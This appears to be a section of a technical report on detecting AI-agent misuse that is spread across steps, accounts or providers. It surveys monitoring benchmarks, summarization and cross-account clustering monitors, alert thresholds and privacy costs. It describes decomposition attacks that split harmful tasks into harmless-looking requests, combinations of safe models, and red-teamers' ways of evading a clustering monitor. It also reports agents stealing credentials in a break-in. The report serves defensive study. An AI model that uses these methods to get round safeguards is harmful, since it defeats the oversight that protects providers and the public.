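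Claude Opus 5 also produced the timing labels, which mark the message where each decomposition window opens. A second model labelled 40 of the same traces and marked the same message in only 27, so differences of a few points in the timing results probably don't mean much. Claude identified no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful traces, and the recall and timing figures exclude them.

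### Judging a trace before anything looks wrong

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) comes closer to the definition of a decomposition attack because it removes the visibly harmful step. Its 1,000 short runs are paired, so that each task is done once honestly and once with a hidden aim. The monitor sees the run only until just before the first openly unethical action and must predict whether one will follow. In one example, an agent handling university admissions publishes the criteria, adjusts the scoring weights and discusses how well applicants fit with particular professors. Each step is normal, but together they prepare the way for choosing certain professors' favourites.

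The benchmark scores monitors by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Half of the runs are harmful, so a monitor that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. Two of the smallest models scored almost exactly 0.67, probably because they flagged nearly everything. GPT-4o scored below that baseline, at 0.61, as did the Qwen3Guard safety classifiers, at 0.18 to 0.26. GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 0.85, but it also wrote the test runs. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.84 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.82.

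Human annotators averaged 0.91 on a sample of the runs, but that average excludes those who scored below 0.3, and the rest agreed with each other only moderately. The gap between people and the best models may therefore be smaller than it looks.

Most of the monitors tested on both datasets scored higher on DecomposedHarm. GPT-5-mini scored 0.94 there and the small model Qwen3-8B scored 0.86, compared with 0.85 and 0.73 on PreAct-Bench. GPT-5.4's scores were much closer, at 0.84 and 0.82. The more innocent the individual steps looked, the worse the monitors did, which suggests that they still rely heavily on single suspicious steps even when they are given the whole sequence.

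Step-by-step reasoning usually hurt performance more here than in the Oxford tests. The F1 score of Qwen3-30B fell from 0.80 to 0.59 when it reasoned before answering. An analysis of the reasoning behind missed cases found that the models often trusted anything that followed a formal procedure, or checked the steps one by one and found nothing wrong with any of them. A monitor that checks steps one by one makes the same mistake as a filter that sees one call at a time, even though it has the whole trace. Prompting the models to consider what the steps would make possible together might help, but the paper doesn't test this. Reasoning did bring the Qwen models' estimates of how likely harm was closer to people's.

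Even PreAct-Bench may be easier than the hardest real cases. Its runs have only 5 to 10 steps, and GPT-5-mini wrote the harmful runs so that each step would advance the hidden aim. In the patent example, the steps before the clean-up request are too common to be good evidence of sabotage, however well a monitor reads traces. The monitor's best chance to catch the sabotage comes at the clean-up, when it could use the earlier steps to identify one of the ZIP files as the only remaining copy.

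### Summarising first and judging afterwards

A run that is too long for a model to read at once has to be compressed. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe the method Anthropic adopted after its October 2024 release of a version of Claude that could operate a computer. One of their concerns was harm that appears only in bulk. A single click by Claude on a website looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

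A model first summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens (word fragments), recording what the user wanted and any effects on the outside world. The original interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens as well as screenshots. Hundreds of these summaries then fit into a single prompt, and the model writes a report on the overall pattern, usually across one user's interactions. The report describes the kinds of use, analyses possible harms, assigns a severity level and cites the interactions that support its conclusions.

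A reviewer reads the report before anyone takes action. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other interactions. The random sample is a sensible precaution because a model that has reached the wrong conclusion might cite only the evidence that supports it.

Anthropic's staff compared first-stage summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of them accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues also measured the precision and recall of the final reports against reviewers' decisions, but they don't publish the results, saying only that the reports were highly reliable indicators of how people were using the system.

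The model's instructions list known harms to flag but also cover other obviously harmful behaviour. At least once, the system flagged something that wasn't on the list, attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Excluding tests of the safeguards, the worst misuse Anthropic had found by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. The system may have caught whatever harmful use there was, but any that never produced an alarming report would be missing from that account.

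Summarising is particularly risky with campaigns made of ordinary steps, because the detail that connects two steps may look trivial when the model summarises the first one. For example, most reviewers would accept "Compressed a document to save space" as an accurate and complete summary, but without the archive's name, the second stage can't detect that a later clean-up destroyed the last copy. METR ran into a related problem when GPT-5.6 Sol summarised the Hugging Face transcripts and left out that a disguised pull request was malicious. The second stage can't easily correct such an omission because it reads only the summary.

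A monitor that reads summaries can cover far more activity than one that rereads every message, including sessions weeks apart. But if each summary covers only one user, a campaign divided among five accounts will appear as five separate summaries, each describing a fifth of the work.

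## Finding campaigns spread over many accounts or agents

Splitting a campaign among several accounts can defeat even a perfect judge of single traces. Suppose one account has an agent map a company's network, and another has an agent check which passwords on a list still work. Administrators often ask for both. If one such request in 1,000 belongs to an attack, a perfect judge gives each trace a 0.1% probability of harm and allows it, which is correct given the evidence in that trace. To detect the campaign, the judge would need evidence that both accounts are working on the same company in the same hour, which neither trace contains.

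A monitor has to combine the details behind the two verdicts, such as the target, the files and addresses involved, the wording of the requests, the timing, and who paid for the accounts. Combining the verdicts alone doesn't help, because both are "probably harmless". The same applies to agents inside one company, like the roughly 1,200 that shared a message board in July 2026, although in that case the company owns all the traces.

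### What one provider can't see

Research on this problem began with questions rather than agents. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, studied an attacker who never gets a forbidden answer but works it out from many permitted ones. They measure how much the attacker has learned by comparing the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before the exchange (p₀) and after it (p₁):

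leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% gives 0.9 × log 9 ≈ 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but gives only 0.02, because the attacker still hardly knows the answer.

In one test, a small model split dangerous biology questions into harmless-looking ones and sent them to a larger model behind a safety filter. Leakage averaged 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak method, and the split questions set off the filter about a third as often. On chemistry questions, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

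Leaks also add up across answers. If a provider limits each answer to a leakage of ε, then k independent answers can leak up to kε. Glukhov and colleagues analyse a defence that returns the real answer only some of the time and an empty one otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst answer would leak 0.5 and the provider wants to leak no more than 1 over 100 answers. Each answer may then leak 0.01 on average, so the model can give the real answer only 0.01/0.5 = 2% of the time. Honest users who ask the same questions also get real answers only 2% of the time. The paper proves that any defence with this kind of guarantee limits what honest users can learn.

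The provider would also need two numbers that it may not have. One is k, the number of questions the attacker has asked. The provider's count restarts at zero with each new account that it can't link to the others. The other is p₀, which depends on what the attacker has already learned elsewhere.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave an attacker two models. A strong model did the difficult, harmless part of a task, and a weak model that seldom refuses did the easy, harmful part. On programming tasks that called for a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither got much above 3% alone. The tasks were synthetic and GPT-4 graded the results, but those weaknesses probably don't explain such a large increase.

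This is a harder limit than the one Glukhov and colleagues found. The company that runs the strong model could combine the records of all its accounts and still find only requests for ordinary, secure programs. The attacker takes the harmful step with the weak model, which may run on their own computer with no provider involved.

### Keeping a record for each user

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a provider could catch such an attacker by reviewing one user's history. A test of covert misuse needs questions that safety-trained models refuse, that weak models get wrong, and that a strong model could answer if it didn't refuse. Two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of a leading set of misuse questions without refusing, so the researchers had to write new ones. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 biology questions,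 along with some on cybersecurity.

GPT-5 refused nearly all the biology questions and got 1.3% right when asked directly. When a weak model split up the questions, sent the pieces to GPT-5 and combined the replies, it got 45% right, or 51% with a better way of splitting them. The best ordinary jailbreak got 19%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some correct answers would have been guesses.

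Llama Guard 3, a filter that read one prompt at a time, could hardly distinguish pieces of these questions from pieces of permitted ones. Its AUC was 0.60 on the pieces (0.5 is chance) and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised its AUC to 0.76 on the pieces and 0.89 on jailbreak prompts.

The simplest way to use a user's history is to read the last few dozen prompts, but this fails if the user asks enough harmless questions between the suspicious ones to push them out of the window. Brown and colleagues instead kept a buffer of up to 30 prompts with the highest suspicion scores from the user's whole history, however old, and had a model judge them together. AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with Llama Guard, a much smaller, specially trained model. Adding harmless prompts still raised the false-positive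 rate for every judge they tried.

The buffer also assumes that one account is one person. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could rotate accounts, but point out that this takes money and effort, that providers could demand stronger proof of identity, and that the rotation may look odd. These points are reasonable for an amateur, but less reassuring for an organisation that can buy accounts by the thousand.

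### Grouping requests from different accounts

A newer paper from some of the same researchers drops that assumption. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, consider a provider with tens of thousands of users and an attacker who can open as many accounts as they like. Each account asks an agent for one piece of a hacking task. The monitor doesn't know which accounts belong together, so it groups requests by what they are about:

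1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. A second model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The system compares it with the average embedding of each existing group, or cluster. If one is close enough, the request joins that cluster. Otherwise it starts a new one.
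3. The cluster keeps its most suspicious texts, with exact duplicates removed. This is how evidence carries forward from one account to the next.
4. The system asks for a closer look if the new request is fairly suspicious by itself, or if the cluster has built up enough evidence from other sessions. For the latter, its highest scores must add up to more than a set total, and enough of them must be above a minimum.
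5. A language model then reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier texts in the cluster, and allows or refuses the request.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the provider refuses any request that scores 0.8 or higher, and reviews a cluster once its four highest scores add up to 1.5. Four accounts each send a request that scores 0.4. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time allows all four. Their scores add up to 1.6 in the cluster, so the fourth request leads to a review, but the attacker has already received answers to the first three.

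The reviewing model has instructions to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and to allow requests that merely mention vulnerabilities or hacking exercises. It must also never obey instructions in the texts it reads, since an attacker wrote some of them.

The system compares each new request only with the cluster averages, because comparing it with every earlier request would take too long on a busy service. Few requests need a review. About 99% of requests therefore took hardly longer than with the ordinary monitor, and the rest had to wait for the second judgement.

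### What the monitor caught

To test this, the researchers built an attack in which a coordinating model was given the goal and delegated separate pieces of it to GPT-5.2 agents. The monitor could read only those agents' conversations. The coordinator, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of the hacking exercises with a standard agent setup but 37–40% when it could delegate. Jones and colleagues had warned about combining models in this way, and this attack does it with agents. GLM-5, a stronger coordinator, solved 90% without help, so an attacker who can run a model like that privately may not need the provider's agents, and the provider would then have nothing to monitor.

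In a first comparison, a monitor that read one transcript at a time caught nearly all the attacks that one account carried out step by step. It caught only about 20% of the attacks divided among accounts, and attackers completed more than twice as many actions before it flagged anything.

The main experiment hid 50 distributed attacks among harmless conversations from collections of coding, customer-service and web-browsing tasks. Harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 10 to 1 or 100 to 1 (for example, 27,200 to 272). An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. Both monitors used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini.

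| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Single transcripts | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single transcripts | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single transcripts | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The single-transcript monitor does far better here than its 20% in the first comparison. The scoring rule is probably part of the reason, because a campaign with more conversations gives the monitor more chances to refuse one. A monitor that refused 3% of all conversations at random would catch about 26% of campaigns with ten conversations. When the monitors are compared fairly, at the same refusal rate on harmless conversations, the cross-account monitor has a moderate lead.

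It also tends to stop campaigns sooner. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the slowest detections (the 99th percentile) came after 25 harmful steps instead of 37. But these figures count missed campaigns at their full length, and the two settings caught 85% and 68% of campaigns, so part of the difference reflects higher recall rather than faster detection.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, though their published figures show the fall in overall performance more clearly than the narrowing. At the lower level of traffic, the cross-account monitor caught over 80% of campaigns while refusing about 3% of harmless conversations. At the higher level, catching 85% required refusing 4.3% of harmless conversations, or about 1,170 out of 27,200. More traffic makes it more likely that some harmless request resembles an attacker's, and a large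 provider would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

The harmless traffic may also have been too easy. It consisted mostly of everyday programming and web tasks, so it wouldn't show whether the monitor would flag 40 students who each ask an agent for help with the same hacking exercise. Their separate accounts would send similar, mildly suspicious requests, which is the pattern the monitor is meant to detect.

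### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of it. They made more than 100,000 attempts across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user names. They found that an attack could be split among neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous texts stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design so that the monitor compares each request with several related clusters and keeps only the strongest evidence in each.

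The monitor was also unexpectedly good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, which don't divide a task among accounts. People who write jailbreaks seldom succeed the first time, so they try variants, often in a new session under a new name, and those variants end up in the same cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. As a single conversation grew longer, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

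The monitor also caught 82% of the sessions in which attackers tried to mislead the reviewing model, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. Six people working on a shared list of tasks probably repeat themselves more than unconnected criminals would, so the benefit against jailbreaks could be smaller in practice. Brown and colleagues say that the monitor does not solve the problem, and that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

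### How providers link accounts in practice

In their own reports, AI companies write more about linking accounts by who controls them than by what the accounts request. The largest published cases involve distillation, or training one model on the output of another. Distillation is a normal technique, but AI companies forbid outsiders from distilling their models without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, and thousands of customers might send something similar. Anthropic became suspicious because variants of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

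It linked the accounts through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. Accounts that it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. In another campaign, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Some accounts belonged to resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

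Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has published its conclusions without most of the evidence. Even if every detail is right, these cases are better evidence about very large campaigns than about small ones. A break-in may need only a few dozen tool calls, rather than the millions of answers needed for training data, so there is much less repetition to find.

Banning accounts one at a time achieves little against such networks. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that after it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, which it attributes to Alibaba, their traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The company now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all of them together. It can also require users it suspects to verify their identity. That may slow an attacker down, but the operator of another banned network returned within days and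 was soon using subscriptions under new identities.

The same report also describes the opposite problem, in which many people share one account. The account was a reseller's relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. A buffer of the account's most suspicious prompts would have mixed these customers' prompts together, and might have made unrelated requests look like a campaign.

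### What providers tell each other

Linking accounts inside one company doesn't help when a campaign is spread across several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that malicious activity seldom stays on one platform and may involve different AI models at different stages. Anthropic gives the example of a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Claude played the invented people who chatted with users, a smaller model from elsewhere suggested replies for the paid human staff, and an image model made the profile pictures. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed that the users were paying to talk to someone who didn't exist. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed its findings to the other companies.

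Companies usually share indicators, such as domain names, network addresses or account names, that others can search for in their own records. For instance, after closing a scam network's accounts, OpenAI sent indicators to industry partners and the authorities. Public reports can also help companies recognize the same actor on different services. OpenAI (2025) says a report by Anthropic revealed that an influence operation on Claude was the work of an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

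Companies also share information formally through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have shared material of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside it. It doesn't report how many campaigns this has exposed. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced that they would also use the Forum to share information on industrial espionage linked to China, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

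These methods work best once someone has found suspicious activity. If an attacker splits a task into two harmless halves and gives each to a different company's agents, neither company has a reason to send an indicator. To find such a campaign directly, the companies would have to compare ordinary traffic, which means exchanging data about customers nobody suspects. They would still miss any part that runs on the attacker's own machines.

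### The privacy objection

Even inside one company, a monitor that joins records across users has to process everyone's conversations, though nearly all users have done nothing wrong. Some will have written about an illness, a lawsuit or an unreleased product. A database that links these conversations by topic, payment method and network address would be valuable to a thief or a government, regardless of why the provider built it.

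Removing names may not be enough to keep people anonymous. Glukhov and colleagues note that researchers have identified people in supposedly anonymous data from combinations of ordinary attributes that were unique to each person. Harmless records can combine into a profile, much as harmless answers can combine into a dangerous answer.

Users can also object to being judged by their similarity to strangers. Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor refuses requests based partly on what other people in the cluster have written. Someone with an innocent question about network security could be refused because an attacker had asked similar questions, and would have no way to find out why. The paper doesn't discuss privacy.

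Anthropic's September report describes a broad search that mostly covered researchers who were apparently doing nothing unusual. The company reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but a few had possible military uses.

One reply is to keep the data only briefly, which limits what a thief could take and how complete a profile the provider could build. The cross-account monitor might suit this policy because it needs to store only the most suspicious texts in each cluster and the averages. But if a campaign outlasted the retention period, the provider would lose the record of its first steps, which are often the least suspicious. Attackers can also exploit the strictest retention settings. Anthropic found that a platform evading its regional restrictions used a service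 with no data retention to hide its customers' requests. The company argues that some retention is necessary to identify misuse.

Another response is to show analysts summaries of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, clusters millions of conversation excerpts to find coordinated abuse, although Brown and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had published figures on how well it does so. A summary of a large group reveals little about any one member, but it may also omit the detail that connects two accounts, in which case an investigator has to read the conversations.

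Providers can also promise that no person will read a conversation until software has flagged something. The privacy this gives depends on the false-positive rate. If people rather than a model had reviewed every refusal in the larger test above, they would have read about 1,170 harmless conversations to catch 85% of 50 campaigns. A flag can also give reviewers access to more than the flagged text. Under Anthropic's summarisation system, for example, reviewers check a random sample that exposes more of what the user wrote.

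Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes roughly this order, with detection first and investigators' review afterwards. It also lists partners and public sources among the ways the company finds concerning activity, so a review can start with an outside tip. The promise doesn't help users who object to any software analysing their conversations, because the software has to read all of them to decide which ones to flag.

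## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the detector

Most of the detectors described so far produce a score, and the defender must decide how high a score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless work. How many false alarms a defender can tolerate depends mainly on how rare the attacks are.

### Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

If a provider handles a million agent sessions, 10 of them harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 9 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one alert in 1,100 would be real. On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions, the same monitor would have a precision of 98.9%.

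The number of true alerts for each false one is

true / false = π/(1 − π) × R/F,

where π is the share of sessions that are harmful, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. In the example, the first factor is about 1/100,000 and the second is 0.9/0.01 = 90. A flag is strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of harm by 90. But the odds were so low to begin with that a flagged session is still almost certainly harmless.

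The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million for true alerts to be as common as false ones. Raising recall to 100% would add only one true alert, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 5,000 false ones.

Some studies of agent monitors use much higher rates. Pramod and colleagues, for example, allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless traces. That limit is a reasonable way to compare monitors on equal terms, but it would be unworkable for a provider whose staff had to read every alert:

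| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9 | 100,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.0009% | 9 | 9 | 1 in 2 |

The table holds recall at 90% in every row, which makes the lower rows look better than they should. A defender usually lowers the false-positive rate by raising the threshold, which also makes the monitor miss more attacks. A monitor that has high recall at a 10% false-positive rate might catch very few attacks at 0.01%.

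Axelsson (1999) made this argument about network break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the thing it detects is. Axelsson imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that logs a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so 20 of the million records contain evidence of an intrusion.

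Suppose a detector catches all 20 intrusive records. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it also flags about 10 harmless records, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of the intrusive records, that share falls to 58%. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real even with perfect recall, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detection system's performance.

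Axelsson assumed these frequencies because real figures were hard to get. A more recent measurement suggests that the assumptions weren't too pessimistic. Ndichu and colleagues cite a study of one large security operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, roughly the proportion in the first row of the table.

The same arithmetic makes overall accuracy a useless measure, because a monitor that never raised an alert would classify 99.999% of the million sessions correctly.

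### Counting cases instead of alerts

If software can first group 10,000 alerts into cases, reviewers don't have to read each alert separately. How much this helps depends on what causes the false alerts.

Suppose the provider can sort its million sessions into 200,000 groups of five, perhaps by customer and project, and the 10 harmful sessions make up two of these groups. It opens a case only when the monitor flags at least two sessions in the same group. With 90% recall on each session, both campaigns would almost certainly become cases. The number of false cases depends on whether the monitor's mistakes within a group are independent:

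| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 10% |
|---|---:|---:|
| False alerts on single sessions | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| False cases, if mistakes are independent | 196 | 16,300 |
| False cases, if mistakes always coincide | 2,000 | 20,000 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, joining alerts can cut the review work by a factor of 50, because two false alarms seldom fall in the same group by chance. But false alarms often have a common cause. If a customer's software tests resemble misuse, the monitor may flag all five of that customer's sessions, and joining alerts then cuts the work only fivefold. At a 10% false-alarm rate, chance alone puts two or more flags in about 8% of harmless groups, so even independent false alarms leave over 16,000 cases to review. Joining alerts therefore works much better when the monitor is already fairly accurate.

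The example also assumes that sessions are grouped correctly. If the attacker used five accounts and the accounts' sessions ended up in five different groups, each group would probably contain only one flag, and the provider would miss the campaign. A case takes longer to read than an alert, so 196 cases may be more work than they seem.

### What analysts do when there are too many alerts

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. Participants confirmed that false alarms were very common, but attributed most to "benign triggers", where the detector correctly recognised the activity it was looking for but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The study is qualitative, so the 99% in its title isn't a measured rate.

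To identify a benign trigger, an analyst needs to know why the activity happened, for example that the company had ordered a security test that week. Making the detector better at recognising the activity doesn't solve the problem. Most false alarms about agents are probably benign triggers, because the agent really did what the detector reported, such as opening a shell and reading configuration files.

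According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts who face a steady stream of poor alerts cope in ways that create blind spots. They write rules that suppress whole types of alert, skim by severity, and rely too much on the severity scores their tools assign. Skimming by severity is especially bad for detecting campaigns made of ordinary steps. Elastic's rule about commonly abused web services, for instance, has low severity because each match means little, so an analyst who reads only severe alerts will never see those matches.

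The survey proposes measuring the problem by the false positive rate, the share of alerts left undecided, and the decline in analysts' accuracy over a shift. The evidence for the third measure is weaker than for the other two because it comes partly from analysts' own impressions of how their judgement suffers.

The share of alerts that nobody reads can matter more than the monitor's recall. A team of five analysts who each spend ten minutes on an alert can read 240 in an eight-hour day. If the million sessions in the example arrive in one day, the monitor produces about 10,009 alerts, and the team can read 2.4% of them. If the analysts choose alerts at random, they will find an average of 0.2 of the 9 flagged attacks. The monitor and team together therefore have a recall of about 2%, even though the monitor's own recall is 90%.

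Suppose the company raises the threshold until the monitor flags only 0.02% of harmless sessions, and recall falls to 60%. The monitor now produces about 206 alerts a day, including 6 of the 10 attacks, and the team reads them all. The company therefore finds far more attacks than before, even though recall is lower. Keeping the original threshold and reading the highest-scoring alerts first would have much the same effect.

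A good way to choose the threshold is by the number of alerts that staff can investigate properly. Researchers can also use this limit when testing a detector. For systems that rank alerts, Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring the quality of the top of the list, with the cut-off set to an analyst's daily caseload, and comparing the result with a simple ranking by severity.

### Choosing a response

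A defender can choose how to respond to each flag. The possible responses differ in what they can prevent and in how much damage they do when the flag is wrong.

| Response | What it can prevent | Cost if the flag is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Nothing immediately, but it keeps evidence for linking later events | Storage, and some loss of privacy |
| Ask a person | Whatever the agent would have done after the review | A reviewer's time |
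| Restrict tools | Specific actions, such as sending data outside the company | Part of the task stalls |
| Pause the run | All further actions in that run | The task stops, perhaps halfway through a change that is unsafe to leave unfinished |
| Suspend the account | Further misuse through that account | A customer loses access to everything |

Interrupting flagged sessions is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the cost of all the needless interruptions. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor in the example would pause about 1,111 harmless sessions for each harmful one. If a needless pause costs $20 in lost work, stopping a harmful session has to prevent more than about $22,000 of damage on average. The break-even point is about $222,000 at a false-positive rate of 10%, but only about $222 at 0.01%. (The $20 is invented, and the real cost would vary a lot between an idle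 experiment and a hospital's booking system.)

A defender can therefore set several thresholds on the same score. A fairly low score might be enough to log the event, because logging has little downside, but suspending an account should require a very high score or a person's decision.

The response to an alert should also depend on how much time is left before the harm. In the phishing trace that Pramod and colleagues use, the agent drafts the email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. If two minutes pass between those messages, a reviewer who looks at the alert an hour later can only limit the damage. Blocking outgoing email until the review would prevent the harm and let the agent continue its other work. If the agent has only started reading public documentation, it is probably fine to ask a person before intervening.

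Whether the harm is reversible also matters. A company can undo an unwanted change to a project if it has kept the earlier version, but it can't take back a password once the agent has sent it to a stranger.

Sometimes the best response to a flag is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) starts from the same base-rate problem and notes that acting on every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. In the example above, one flag raises the odds of harm from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,100. A second independent flag of the same strength would raise them to about 1 in 12, and a third would make harm about seven times as likely as no harm.

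But flags from one monitor on one run are seldom independent, because the monitor may misunderstand the same command each time. Waiting for more flags also gives a real attacker more time. Waiting makes the most sense early in a run, when the agent has little access and little to destroy.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published about a month after the Hugging Face break-in, gives more detail about the company's 30-minute rule for pausing its own agents. The rule applies when an agent's activity probably breaks a critical security boundary, in which case the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The company also aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, so about an hour could pass between detection and someone stopping the run.

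That would have been quick enough on July 19, when the agents stole more credentials two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. It may be too slow for an agent that already has the access it needs. Stopping for every unexplained alert is sensible if such alerts are rare, but if there were dozens a day, staff would have an incentive to declare them false as fast as possible.

### Too few harmless controls

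Researchers need many harmless sessions to find out whether a detector's false-positive rate is low enough. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent harmless sessions, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. With no false alarms in 1,000 sessions, the rate could therefore still be 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million harmless sessions. To show that the rate is no higher than about 9 per million, researchers would need about 330,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

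None of the agent benchmarks described in this report comes close to showing that a monitor raises few enough false alarms for a large provider. Their results can still show that one monitor is better than another, or that a monitor raises too many false alarms to use.

The harmless test cases also have to resemble the legitimate work that triggers false alarms in practice. Almost any detector would do well on a million requests for spelling corrections. A better test would include administrators' sessions, authorised security tests and students working on the same hacking exercise. These cases are harder to collect, partly because someone has to confirm that they are harmless.

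Simulated tools, like those in the Oxford traces, leave out many of the dead ends of real runs. These dead ends can make honest work look suspicious and can also hide an attack. Running real tools is slower, but it tests the detector on the kind of messy runs it will have to handle.

### The DARPA datasets

Researchers can seldom share a company's security logs, so they have relied heavily on attacks staged by DARPA. Axelsson based some assumptions on DARPA's 1998 evaluation, in which some detectors had apparently achieved low false-alarm rates. But Axelsson pointed out that the developers had received training data very similar to the final test data. That made it hard to tell whether their systems could suppress false alarms on an unfamiliar network.

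Much of the later work on alert correlation and attack stages, including HOLMES, also relied on DARPA's exercises. These exercises are useful because professionals carried out the attacks, the logs record them in detail, and researchers can repeat each other's tests.

The drawback is that many teams have now worked on the same few attacks. Even a researcher who never tunes a detector on the test data will have read papers about which designs work on it, and will probably start from one of them. A high score may then partly reflect what the field has learned about those attacks.

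In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight leading provenance-based detectors in a common framework to test them under the same conditions. Recent papers had reported nearly perfect detection, but the re-evaluation found nine shortcomings that hindered practical use. The researchers also built a lightweight detector, VELOX, which performed well compared with the more elaborate ones.

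If a simple method does as well as a complicated one, the added complexity may be fitting quirks of the dataset, or the attacks may be too easy to require it. Comparing a system only with other complicated systems wouldn't reveal either problem. Ndichu and colleagues recommend that correlation researchers always include a simple method of grouping alerts for comparison.

Detection scores also leave out much of what a company has to pay for. *Are we there yet?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) used interviews, a questionnaire, a literature review and its own measurements to find out what industry wants from provenance-based products. All the industry experts thought these products would be more effective than conventional ones, but they worried about the operating cost. The study found three gaps between research and industry's needs: researchers overlooked the load on customers' computers,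 their systems used too much server memory, and they had not balanced the cost of sorting alarms against the cost of interpreting them.

The last of these matters for joining alerts. A system that joins alerts into large graphs can halve the number of alarms, but if each graph takes an analyst twice as long to understand, the analyst saves no time.

### Tuning on test data, and attackers who don't adapt

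Researchers should set a detector's threshold before they see the test results. HOLMES's main test didn't meet this standard, and some of Pramod and colleagues' harm-window scores fell when they set the thresholds in advance.

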